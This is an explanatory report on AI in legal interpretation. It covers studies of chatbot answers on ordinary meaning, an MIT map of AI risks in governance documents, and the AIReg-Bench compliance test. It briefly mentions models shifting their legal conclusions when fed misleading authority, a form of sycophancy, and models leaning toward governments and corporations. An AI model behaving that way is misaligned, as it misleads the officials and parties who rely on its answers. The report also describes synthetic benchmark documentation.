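Lawyers often explain the problem with an invented rule, "No vehicles in the park", which plainly keeps out cars. Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues (2025), in *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?*, ask whether it also covers bicycles and ambulances. An electric scooter is harder still, because whoever wrote the rule may never have seen one. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and no drafter can foresee all the doubtful ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A.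 Hart, who made the example famous, called this open texture.

Judges use several guides in doubtful cases. One is ordinary meaning, or what a typical speaker would understand by the word. When the Supreme Court heard a case about the 1991 robocall law, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful approach would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Another guide is the rule's purpose. Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues imagine a judgment that accepts that a bicycle is a vehicle but exempts it from a park's ban on vehicles because the ban exists to keep the park quiet. A third is precedent. If a higher court has held that a bicycle is a vehicle, lower courts must follow that ruling whatever a poll would show.

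These guides can conflict. Most people might call an electric scooter a vehicle, although it makes almost no noise. A model that correctly reports how people use the word therefore answers only part of the legal question.

### Judge Newsom's proposal

Asking chatbots what legal language means became prominent in 2024 with *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a case in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, in which he described asking chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and suggested that models might help judges interpret legal texts. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked chatbots about "physically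 restrained", a phrase in a sentencing provision. The issue was whether the phrase covers threatening someone with a gun without touching them.

Newsom argued that language models should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word because they train on "a mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. The argument is attractive because the alternatives are weak. A judge's intuition is one person's view, a dictionary lists possible senses without showing which one fits, and a survey takes time and money.

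Law scholars Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tested the idea on the park rule by asking GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects are vehicles. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT's answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well. Posner and Saran also complain that many studies of this kind never define "reasonably".

### Nine ways to ask one question

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested Newsom's argument on a larger scale in *Prompting from the bench*. They used 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study. In that study, more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States judged whether a policy covered a loss, with about 30 people judging each dispute. In one dispute, Steve's car insurance covers damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages his GPS device.

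The researchers put every dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Each wording asked for a verdict of covered or not covered, so a reliable model would give the same answer all nine times. The table shows the wordings for Steve's claim. The percentages, calculated from the study's counts, show how often a model's verdict under each wording differed from the verdict it gave under most of the nine.

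| Question | Verdict differed from the model's majority |
|---|---|
| Is Steve covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is Steve covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is Steve not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Do you agree that Steve is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that Steve is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that Steve is not covered? | 50% |
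| Do you disagree that Steve is covered? | 61% |

Twelve of the 15 models changed their verdict on every dispute, including Steve's claim, depending on which of the nine wordings they were given. The verdict stayed the same under all the wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the most consistent model, accounted for five of those nine.

The researchers acknowledge that some of these wordings would confuse people too. A fairer comparison leaves out the four that caused the most trouble. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under all five remaining wordings in 92 of the 138 disputes, so its verdict changed in a third of them.

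The share of losses that one 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama judged covered changed by 46 percentage points when the question changed from "do you agree" that the person is covered to "do you agree" that the person is not covered. A party with an interest in the outcome could keep rewording the question until it got the answer it wanted.

Some models' verdicts hardly depended on the facts. Three models gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes when given the plain yes-or-no question. One base model (a model without further training in following instructions) gave an answer that contradicted itself. The answer first stated that a slow leak was not covered because the damage was not sudden, then that it was covered because the damage was sudden.

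The researchers also compared the models with the human respondents. They checked whether a model made "covered" more probable, relative to "not covered", as the share of people who thought the loss was covered rose. They measured the fit with R², which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. GPT-4 did best, with 0.60 on the plain question. The larger instruction-tuned Llama reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27.

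GPT-4's scores predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, using a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority view in 61%.

One of GPT-4's worst errors involved Belinda, a sculptor who fills her bathtub with paint. The tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did, presumably because paint is not water. The researchers told GPT-4 to consider how ordinary speakers understand "internal source", which a bathtub plainly is, while the human respondents only judged whether the policy covered the claim. This difference in instructions may explain some of the gap between models and people.

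The models are also old. Apart from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, they were freely available, and some had been trained only to predict text. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument depends on how much text models train on. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Petersen and two members of the same research group later tested GPT-5 on similar disputes. According to Purushothama and colleagues, its verdicts with reasoning switched on were fairly stable across wordings but still did not track human judgments well.

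### Models and federal judges on the same cases

An insurance question a few sentences long leaves out most of what a judge sees. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave models the case materials that US federal judges had received in earlier experiments.

*Judge AI* used an appeal based on a real war crimes case, in which a military chief had supplied an army that attacked civilians. The tribunal's statute punishes aiding and abetting, and the question was whether those words cover a person who did not specifically direct the help towards the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that supported conviction, and others received one that supported acquittal. The defendant's character also varied, although it had no bearing on the legal question. He either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

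Thirty-one federal judges had decided the case. When the precedent supported conviction, they always upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction but upheld the sympathetic defendant's only 40% of the time. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times, upholding the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 24 times and the sympathetic defendant's all 25 times. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

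A precedent that supported acquittal lowered GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions from 98% to about 76%. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so GPT-4o could depart from them. Law students had decided much as GPT-4o did, which Posner and Saran take as a reason to doubt that the model was better at judging than the professionals.

They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. Sympathy still didn't affect its rulings when they told it to take sympathy into account. When they told it to adopt various legal philosophies in the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, it upheld the conviction every time. Of these changes, only asking GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, instead of ruling as a judge, made the defendant's character affect its answers. It then also followed the precedent more closely. The facts and the law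 were the same, so the framing of the question again changed the answer.

In 12 of 14 further runs with later models and different settings, the decisions were again closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the exception, and at one setting it tended to decide against the precedent.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with an ordinary car accident. A court in Wyoming or South Dakota had to choose between the law of Kansas, which capped the victim's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and that of Nebraska, which allowed the full $750,000. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran took that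 to mean the state where both parties lived.

In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the answer that the designers counted as correct, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. Among older models, GPT-4o was correct in 90% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 50%. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the parties' home state, even in Wyoming, where the rule required the law of the place of the accident.

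These results support relying on recent models to apply a stated rule when the prompt contains the relevant cases and both sides' arguments, but an official who asks whether a statute covers a new product usually gives the model much less.

### Testing the argument for asking models

Newsom's argument assumes, among other things, that a model's answer reflects how people use words because its training text does. That text includes a great deal of everyday writing, but also dictionaries, textbooks and forum debates about what words mean. Purushothama and colleagues think models probably draw on these sources when someone asks for a definition. The answer would then reflect what people say about a word more than how they use it.

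Their results also suggest that exposure to text is not enough. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models reached an R² of only 0.25 before instruction tuning and 0.52 after it. Some of the difference arises because base models are poor at answering questions. But the better fit came with training that the developer designed, so a model's answer reflects more than English usage. Models may also have little usage to learn from when people have only begun to write about a product.

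A second premise is that the answer does not depend on who asks, when, or with which model. Several studies count against it.

- Jonathan Choi, a law professor, generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the answers depended considerably on the phrasing, as Purushothama and colleagues report.
- Carissa Chen put 100 historical questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models and found that answers changed over time, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*.
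- Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test that asked whether to break a contract for a better deal if the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 advised breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The question called for advice and not for the meaning of a text, but it shows how much can depend on the choice of model.

Finding the best prompt requires human answers to compare the model's with, which limits the defenders' reply that better prompts would help. The researchers had such answers, so they could tell that the plain yes-or-no question worked best for GPT-4. A judge would need the model only for new questions, which have no such answers. Newer models are less sensitive to wording, though.

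Asking a model the same question many times helps less than it seems to, because repeating the question doesn't remove bias caused by its wording. Purushothama and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer, so the differences between wordings were not random variation that repetition would average out. Asking the question in many wordings is better, though someone still has to choose the wordings.

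Law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who support using models, suggest in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) that the parties to a contract name the model in advance, so that nobody can pick a favourable one after a dispute begins. This makes sense for contracts, but the companies and people a statute affects never agreed on a model, and an official who wants to know whether the statute covers a new risk chooses one after the question has arisen.

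Newer models probably haven't solved the problem either. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including reasoning models, on constitutional arguments. The models labelled fewer than 70% of the 196,000 test cases correctly, and features with no logical bearing on the argument heavily influenced their answers.

A third premise is that the model's answer matches what ordinary people would say, and the defenders have more evidence for this one. Eric Martínez compared GPT-4 with laypeople on questions from decided US cases and found that it agreed with the majority 78% of the time, or 83% where there was a clear majority. He concluded that models track lay opinion at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues respond that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Martínez's comparison with courts is fair,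 since a judge who rejects the model must use another method that also makes mistakes. It supports using the model to roughly estimate public opinion.

Other studies show how models' judgments of what is reasonable differ from people's. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models reproduced the direction of lay judgments but often exaggerated or understated the size of the effects. For example, models and people both gave more weight to social norms than to economic costs when judging carelessness. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked 25 questions about what is reasonable and found that models tended to agree with people, but varied less among themselves and appeared to lean towards governments and corporations. That lean could affect the answer an official gets when asking a model whether a statute requiring "reasonable" precautions covers a company's conduct.

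The last premise, that ordinary meaning answers the legal question, is often false because purpose and precedent can override ordinary meaning. Supplying the precedents in the prompt carries a risk, because misleading legal authority can displace what a model has learned. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that this happened more easily in large reasoning models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, than in a smaller Llama model.

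Newsom made a more modest claim in *Deleon*, that models are an aid to use alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. This is easier to defend, but a model helps only if it adds independent evidence. If its answer mostly repeats dictionary definitions, a judge who cites both a dictionary and a model counts largely the same evidence twice.

Arbel and Hoffman make a similar case for treating a model's output as evidence that the other side can challenge. To check that output, they hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the text. Laypeople succeeded about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. The hidden term provides a known right answer, which critics had said was missing when anyone tried to check a model's reading of a legal text.

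Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the method might extend even to statutes. The models were nearly perfect at recovering a hidden contract term when it was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. The parties had also written the term down, whereas a legislature that never considered voice cloning or electric scooters left no such term for a model to recover.

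### Why one confident "yes" misleads

A model that gives a single answer to a disputed question can mislead. In one variant of the South Dakota version of the car accident, the crash happened in Nebraska, both parties lived in Kansas and the victim was the more sympathetic party. GPT-5 applied Kansas law in all 25 runs, but only 18% of the judges did. The rest applied Nebraska law, which gave the victim three times as much for her pain and suffering. An official who took 25 identical answers to mean the outcome was nearly certain would have been wrong about most of these judges, although only a few of the 61 saw this variant.

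The judges may have been right about the law. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard permits only one answer, because it tells courts to weigh several connections between the case and each state. In another variant, one judge reasoned that Kansas law should apply because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place in Kansas. GPT-5 always applied the law of the shared home state, but that consistency doesn't show that courts would accept its reading.

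Suppose 60 of 100 judges would hold that a fraud statute covers a new kind of scam. A model that always picks the majority view would answer "yes" every time, but there would be a 40% chance that a court would disagree. A ministry told only "yes" would see no need to amend the statute, even though it might have added a clarifying sentence if it had known the question was open. In a real example of this kind of uncertainty, appeals courts disagree over whether a text message is a "call".

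As with false citations, asking the model how confident it is would not reliably fix this. Waldon and colleagues propose asking the model for arguments for and against a reading instead of a verdict. Lawyers can then check each argument against the statute and the cases without relying on the model's judgment.

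## The MIT map of which AI risks governance documents cover

For their AI Governance Map, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a language model rate more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents on how well each one covers 24 types of AI risk. That comes to about 24,000 judgments. It would be a mistake to read a low count on the map as a gap in the law or a high count as protection, partly because of which documents the map includes.

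### The archive and the list of risks

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built with researchers at Purdue University. According to Arnold, Schiff and colleagues in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, human screeners look through sources such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register for documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. They exclude bills that mention AI only in the preamble, but can include a rule on algorithmic decisions that never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

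AGORA mostly leaves out generally applicable law. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET group that runs the archive, says in its *Documentation* that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is out of scope, but federal guidance applying the Act to discriminatory AI is in scope. By the same rule, the FCC's 2024 ruling on cloned voices could qualify, while the 1991 robocall law it interprets would not. The group excluded general law because the list is potentially endless and people can dispute whether any one law applies to AI. That limit is sensible for an archive, but it removes much of the law that a claim that existing law covers a risk would rely on.

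AGORA also splits up large laws. It stores the AI provisions scattered through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence law, as separate documents. A defence act with 30 AI sections could therefore count as 30 documents, compared with one for a banking law that has a single AI section.

Annotators tag AGORA's documents by hand with 77 codes for topics such as bias and security, and a second person reviews each set of tags. As a test, two separate pairs of annotators tagged the same 21 documents. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, but it was as low as 0.43 for some codes. So even trained people with detailed definitions sometimes disagree about whether a law addresses a topic.

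The 24 types of risk come from another MIT project, *The AI risk repository* (2024), which drew 1,725 risk categories and subcategories from 74 documents, most of them published after 2020. The types include discrimination, fraud, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems.

### Choosing a model

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reported on a pilot of the map in October 2025. According to CSET, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to rate more than 950 documents. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who built on the map in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, add that the six documents came from several US jurisdictions and that the comparison considered cost as well as agreement.

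Neither account reports how often Claude agreed with the reviewers. Both describe it as the best choice among the five models, but it could still make many mistakes.

The six pilot documents are also too few to show how often a model misses or imagines the rarer risks, even if the researchers picked them for variety. In the later study, Claude found only nine documents out of 684 that mentioned multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other. A random sample of six of those documents would have had about an 8% chance of including at least one of the nine.

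A related MIT project, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), used a model to classify measures for reducing AI risks, and people reviewed every classification. Doing the same for the governance map would mean checking about 24,000 ratings.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) announced an expanded version of the map that covers more than 1,000 documents. The additions include each document's legislative status and the stage of an AI system's life that the document governs.

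### Mentioning a topic and covering a risk

According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of the April report, the researchers also replaced a five-point scoring scale with a three-point one that they considered more reliable. They revised the instructions to make the model less overconfident. Raters agree more easily on a shorter scale, partly because it gives them fewer ways to differ, so better agreement alone would not show that the model understands the documents better.

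| Score | Rule for a risk |
|---|---|
| 1, no coverage | The document does not mention the risk |
| 2, minimal coverage | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures |
| 3, good coverage | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more |

Under a note to the scoring rules, a document earns a 2 or a 3 only if it addresses the risk itself rather than just mentioning the topic. For example, one of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning regulation and oversight too weak to keep pace with AI. A law that sets up an oversight board counts as covering this risk only if it also describes how the board might fail or become ineffective.

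This rule helps prevent false claims of coverage, but it can also miss real coverage, because statutes often impose a duty without describing the danger behind it. For example, a law that gives a regulator more staff and stronger powers may do more to prevent governance failure than a report that explains how regulators fail, but only the report clearly meets the rule.

The scores also depend too much on length. Arnold and colleagues quote a rule that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. On its own, that single sentence would be too specific for a score of 2, which is for text that describes no measures, and probably too short for a 3. A paragraph that orders an agency to study bias in hiring tools and lays out the procedure could score higher, although it gives job applicants no protection.

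The three points also leave out whether anyone can enforce the document. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on an effective altruism forum, used a scale from 0 to 3 that distinguishes between mentioning a risk, making provisions for it and enforcing those provisions. The post found average scores of 1.04 for risks of losing control of AI and 0.30 for economic risks. Economic risks also get little coverage in the MIT data, but the two sources differ on control. Claude found the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in only 38 of the 684 federal documents, fewer than mention discrimination or privacy. The post covered prominent AI policy, while the MIT study mainly covered documents written by federal lawmakers and agencies, so the choice of documents probably explains much of the difference.

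### The "governance failure" fault

The pilot listed governance failure first among the most covered risks, but an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model interpreted the category too poorly for this result to be reliable. Governance documents are full of words such as "oversight", "framework" and "risk management", and the model seems to have treated them as evidence that a document covers governance failure.

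The fault remains after the April changes. The newsletter's summary lists it as a remaining limitation and says that broad terms such as "risk management" tend to trigger it. The current page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the model overstates coverage when governance language is present, and that the scores should be treated as indicative of broad patterns. The page still ranks governance failure second among the most covered risks.

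The Westlaw survey tool made a similar mistake about food stamps in Alaska, when it answered "yes" based on text about a related subject. The mistake is harder to notice in the MIT map because the two subjects share a name. Nearly every document in an archive of AI governance concerns governance, so a model that responds to the word "governance" could make this mistake hundreds of times.

No one has published an error rate for these ratings, but we can calculate how many errors would change the rankings. In the September 2026 study, Claude rated 267 documents as mentioning governance failure and 107 of those as covering it well, more than for any other risk. If a third of the 107 ratings were wrong, governance failure would lose first place to security vulnerabilities, which had 73. It would drop out of the five most mentioned risks if about 40% of the 267 mentions were wrong. Neither error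 rate seems far-fetched, because the project once told readers to disregard this category.

Hung and colleagues list reliance on model classifications as a limitation, but they do not mention this fault. Their abstract includes governance among the risks that receive more attention, a conclusion that the earlier warning ruled out.

### What Claude found in 684 federal documents

For the September study, Hung and colleagues kept only the US federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They measured breadth as the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth as the share of those mentions that reach good coverage.

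| Risk | Documents that mention it (of 684) | With good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
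| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | none |

No risk had a depth above 50%, so most documents that mention a risk give it no more than a few sentences. Hung and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want to keep rules flexible or avoid repeating existing standards, or that they may be acknowledging risks without acting on them. The counts cannot show which explanation is right.

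Work by people supports some of the broad pattern. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* uses the archive's own tags to analyze 147 laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Security and reliability were the two most common risk-related concepts in those laws, and Claude also put security first and robustness near the top. The two analyses overlap only partly, because the archive defines its tags differently and the 147 laws are a subset of federal documents, but the comparison suggests that Claude is not wildly wrong about the common risks.

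The figures for rare risks are much less reliable. Claude reported nine mentions of multi-agent risks. If it wrongly found these risks in just 1% of the documents that don't discuss them, about seven of the nine would be false. The 11% depth score rests on one document. Hung and colleagues advise caution with depth scores when few documents mention a risk.

The study's appendix also mistakenly swaps the definitions of two risks, "fraud and scams" and "cyberattacks and weapons". The counts are unaffected if the error is only in the printed table, but if Claude worked from the swapped definitions, the 160 documents counted under fraud might concern weapons and malware instead.

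### The comparison with 272 experts

Hung and colleagues compared the documents with a late-2025 MIT survey that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after each one. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. They rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

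The researchers converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and subtracted the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − (documents mentioning both risk and sector) / (documents mentioning the risk)

The experts gave finance and insurance a 5 for fraud, so the first term is 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 0.8. It would be zero only if every federal AI document that mentions fraud also mentioned finance. Hung and colleagues recognise that most of the divergences are positive because of how they built the measure. They say it can rank sectors against each other but cannot measure the size of any gap.

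Each sector's combined score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared results. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a sector that receives more attention than its vulnerability suggests also gets a higher score. A high combined score therefore does not always show neglect, though this matters little for finance, where the ratings are high and the shares are low.

A second version also accounts for depth. It replaces the sector's share with √(share × adjusted depth), where adjusted depth is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the proportion of documents with good coverage. If the depth for finance and fraud matches finance's overall depth of 39%, the adjusted depth is 0.45, the square root of 0.20 × 0.45 is 0.30, and the divergence falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The 0.1 keeps the square root from dropping to zero when every mention is superficial. When the researchers tried 0.05 instead, health care and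 national security swapped places, but the ranking otherwise changed little.

Finance had the largest divergence when the researchers counted only mentions, and finance and health care had the two largest when they also considered depth. Experts gave finance a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet it appears in only 93 of the 684 documents. Health care appears in 170, and national security in 415.

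Part of this contrast comes from how AGORA divides documents. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's analysis, most of the 147 enacted laws were sections of defence authorization acts. Counting each section as a document raises the share of national security and lowers the shares of other areas. Hung and colleagues also note that a narrow provision and a major executive action count equally. For example, one enacted document in their set is a section on a National Weather Service research fellowship in hydrology, and it lists AI as a possible research priority.

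The experts rated how vulnerable a sector is to a risk, not how well the law protects it, so their ratings don't measure the need for new law. They may have rated a sector vulnerable because a failure there would hurt many people, and legislators have often regulated such sectors heavily for the same reason. The comparison could therefore single out the sectors with the most existing law.

### Why a low score is not a gap: finance and health care

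The problem is clearest in finance, because the Emerging Technology Observatory lists securities regulation among its examples of law that AGORA leaves out. FINRA's notice on AI pointed firms to rules of this kind. A dataset that contains the notice but not the rules would make finance look barely regulated.

Hung and colleagues themselves write that finance and health care tend to be heavily regulated, and that general rules outside the archive may apply to AI. They add that AI could still bring risks to these sectors that such rules do not fully address, such as opaque decisions and algorithmic manipulation. US lenders' duty to explain credit refusals already deals with some opaque decisions, but it does not cover others that a bank might make with AI, such as flagging a customer's payment as suspicious.

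Federal rules on medical devices and the privacy of patient records predate modern AI, and AGORA would normally include only documents that adapt them to AI. A hospital's chatbot might fall under the privacy rules, the device rules, both or neither, depending on what it does and who runs it. To find out, a lawyer would have to apply the five steps of a coverage claim to each provision. The map doesn't show whether these rules cover the chatbot, because it has no entries for provisions that never mention AI.

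In another example, Claude found no mention of discrimination in 597 of the 684 documents (87%). But the archive leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which already prohibits much of the discrimination that a hiring tool might cause. The 87% is therefore not a measure of the gap in the law, because it counts documents that had no need to repeat the Act.

For multi-agent risks, a low score is more suggestive of a gap in the law. Hung and colleagues say that the contractual duties of AI agents, and accountability for the harm they cause, are still underdeveloped. If one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent drive a price to an absurd level, contract law will apply, but lawyers may disagree about whether the deal binds the companies. Coverage would then be contested, and the map can't distinguish contested coverage from a gap. Counting documents that mention AI therefore can't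 settle the dispute over whether existing law is enough for AI.

### Why a high score is not protection

A high score can overstate protection because many of the documents have no legal force. AGORA marks each document as proposed, enacted or defunct. According to the newsletter's summary of the April report, the great majority of documents in the map count as "hard law", meaning legally binding in form, but only 44% of those are enacted, while 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals. If the same proportions held for the 107 federal documents with good coverage of governance failure, about 47 of them would be in force.

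The September study selected documents by date and jurisdiction, whether or not they were in force. Hung and colleagues describe the result as a measure of "documentary attention", which is fair, although readers may take the word "coverage" in their tables to mean more than that. Users can restrict the online map to enacted documents, which deals with the problem of legal status but not with the others.

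Enacted laws may also do little about the risk they discuss. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that most of the 147 enacted laws commission studies, assess AI systems, fund activities, bring people together or call for further governance documents. Very few set performance requirements or place other concrete demands on AI systems. One law requires the National Security Agency to set up an AI security centre to develop guidance and promote secure practices. That law might well earn a good score for security vulnerabilities, but it would not require private companies to fix them.

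The map can include a law that gives victims of faked media no direct help and miss one that lets them sue. The AGORA archive includes the IOGAN Act because it directs the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated and synthesized content. That research does not directly help someone whose voice a scammer has cloned. A search of AGORA would find this act but miss the 1991 robocall law, which lets people who receive cloned-voice calls sue for damages.

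A detailed document does not guarantee enforcement either. Hung and colleagues assessed how much detail a document gives about its measures, not whether those measures work. They describe documents that tell agencies to draw up a roadmap for managing security weaknesses but set no criteria for judging the result.

### Validation still under way

According to the project's home page at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the researchers have evaluated the model's classifications for reliability, but a systematic validation study is still under way. In the meantime, they use spot-checks to find misclassified documents and improve the tool. Hung and colleagues recommend more extensive validation and methods to account for uncertainty in the model's ratings in the final figures, but their tables give counts without margins of error.

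The map also lags behind current law. It uses a copy of AGORA from March 23, 2026, but the Emerging Technology Observatory released a newer version, *AGORA Dataset* (2026), on June 16. The federal study's coverage ends in January.

Spot-checking documents that Claude scored as covering a risk would reveal overclaimed coverage, but finding missed coverage takes far more reading. A reviewer could check the nine federal documents that Claude scored as covering multi-agent risks in a day, but would have to sample the other 675 to estimate how many it had overlooked. Even if the reviewer read 100 of those and found no missed coverage, Claude could plausibly have overlooked as many as 3% of the 675, or about 20 documents, more than twice as many as it found.

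## Checking AI systems against the EU AI Act

Companies that sell AI systems in the European Union usually know that the EU AI Act applies to them, but need to find out whether a particular system complies. By some estimates, assessing one system takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500, which helps explain the growing interest in using language models for the work. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the first open test of how well models do this.

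### Risk classes and duties

The Act's duties depend on how risky a system is. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High risk.** These systems may go on sale only if they meet a long list of requirements. One group consists of safety components in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery. The other consists of uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as sorting CVs or scoring loan applicants.
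- **Limited risk.** These systems mainly have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else falls here, and the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

AIReg-Bench covers five of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires a risk management process, and Article 10 sets rules for the data used to build the AI. Article 12 requires logs, Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company that develops a system, called the provider, must assess it against the requirements before selling it. A company that uses the system, called the deployer, has separate duties.

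### How AIReg-Bench works

Assessors rely heavily on a system's technical documentation, but companies publish almost none of it. Marino and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional systems, in three stages.

1. The model invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including traffic safety, exam monitoring, hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch.
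2. For each system and article, it wrote profiles of how the system might subtly break the rule. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.
3. It wrote an excerpt to fit each profile, without stating whether the system complied.

SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, a fictional product, predicts road hazards. Its maker trained it mainly on data from wealthy central districts. Poorer and outlying areas contained about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports. The excerpt describes how the company collected and cleaned the data, and a reader has to decide whether these practices satisfy Article 10.

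Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student rated the excerpts. Three of the six scored each excerpt from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) for the probability that it showed compliance. The median score became the reference answer.

The raters often disagreed. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.651 out of 1, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Two raters accounted for much of the disagreement, because one was consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient. Without them, agreement rises to 0.786. Three raters gave one excerpt on credit scoring scores of 1, 5 and 5, so the reference answer was 5, although one of them thought compliance very unlikely.

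### How closely the models matched the experts

Ten models received the same documents as the raters, similar instructions and the text of the relevant article. Unlike the models, the raters could also look things up elsewhere. The table shows how often each model's score equalled, exceeded or fell below the experts' median. The last column shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones.

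| Model | Same score | Too high | Too low | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.863 |
| Grok 4 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% | 0.829 |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 0.849 |
| Grok 3 mini | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 0.775 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0.772 |
| o3 mini | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% | 0.624 |
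| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% | 0.696 |
| o3 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% | 0.723 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. In a further check on 60 excerpts, Marino and colleagues tested whether a model could replace one of three human raters without making the scores less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace any of the three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two, and the other seven models could replace none.

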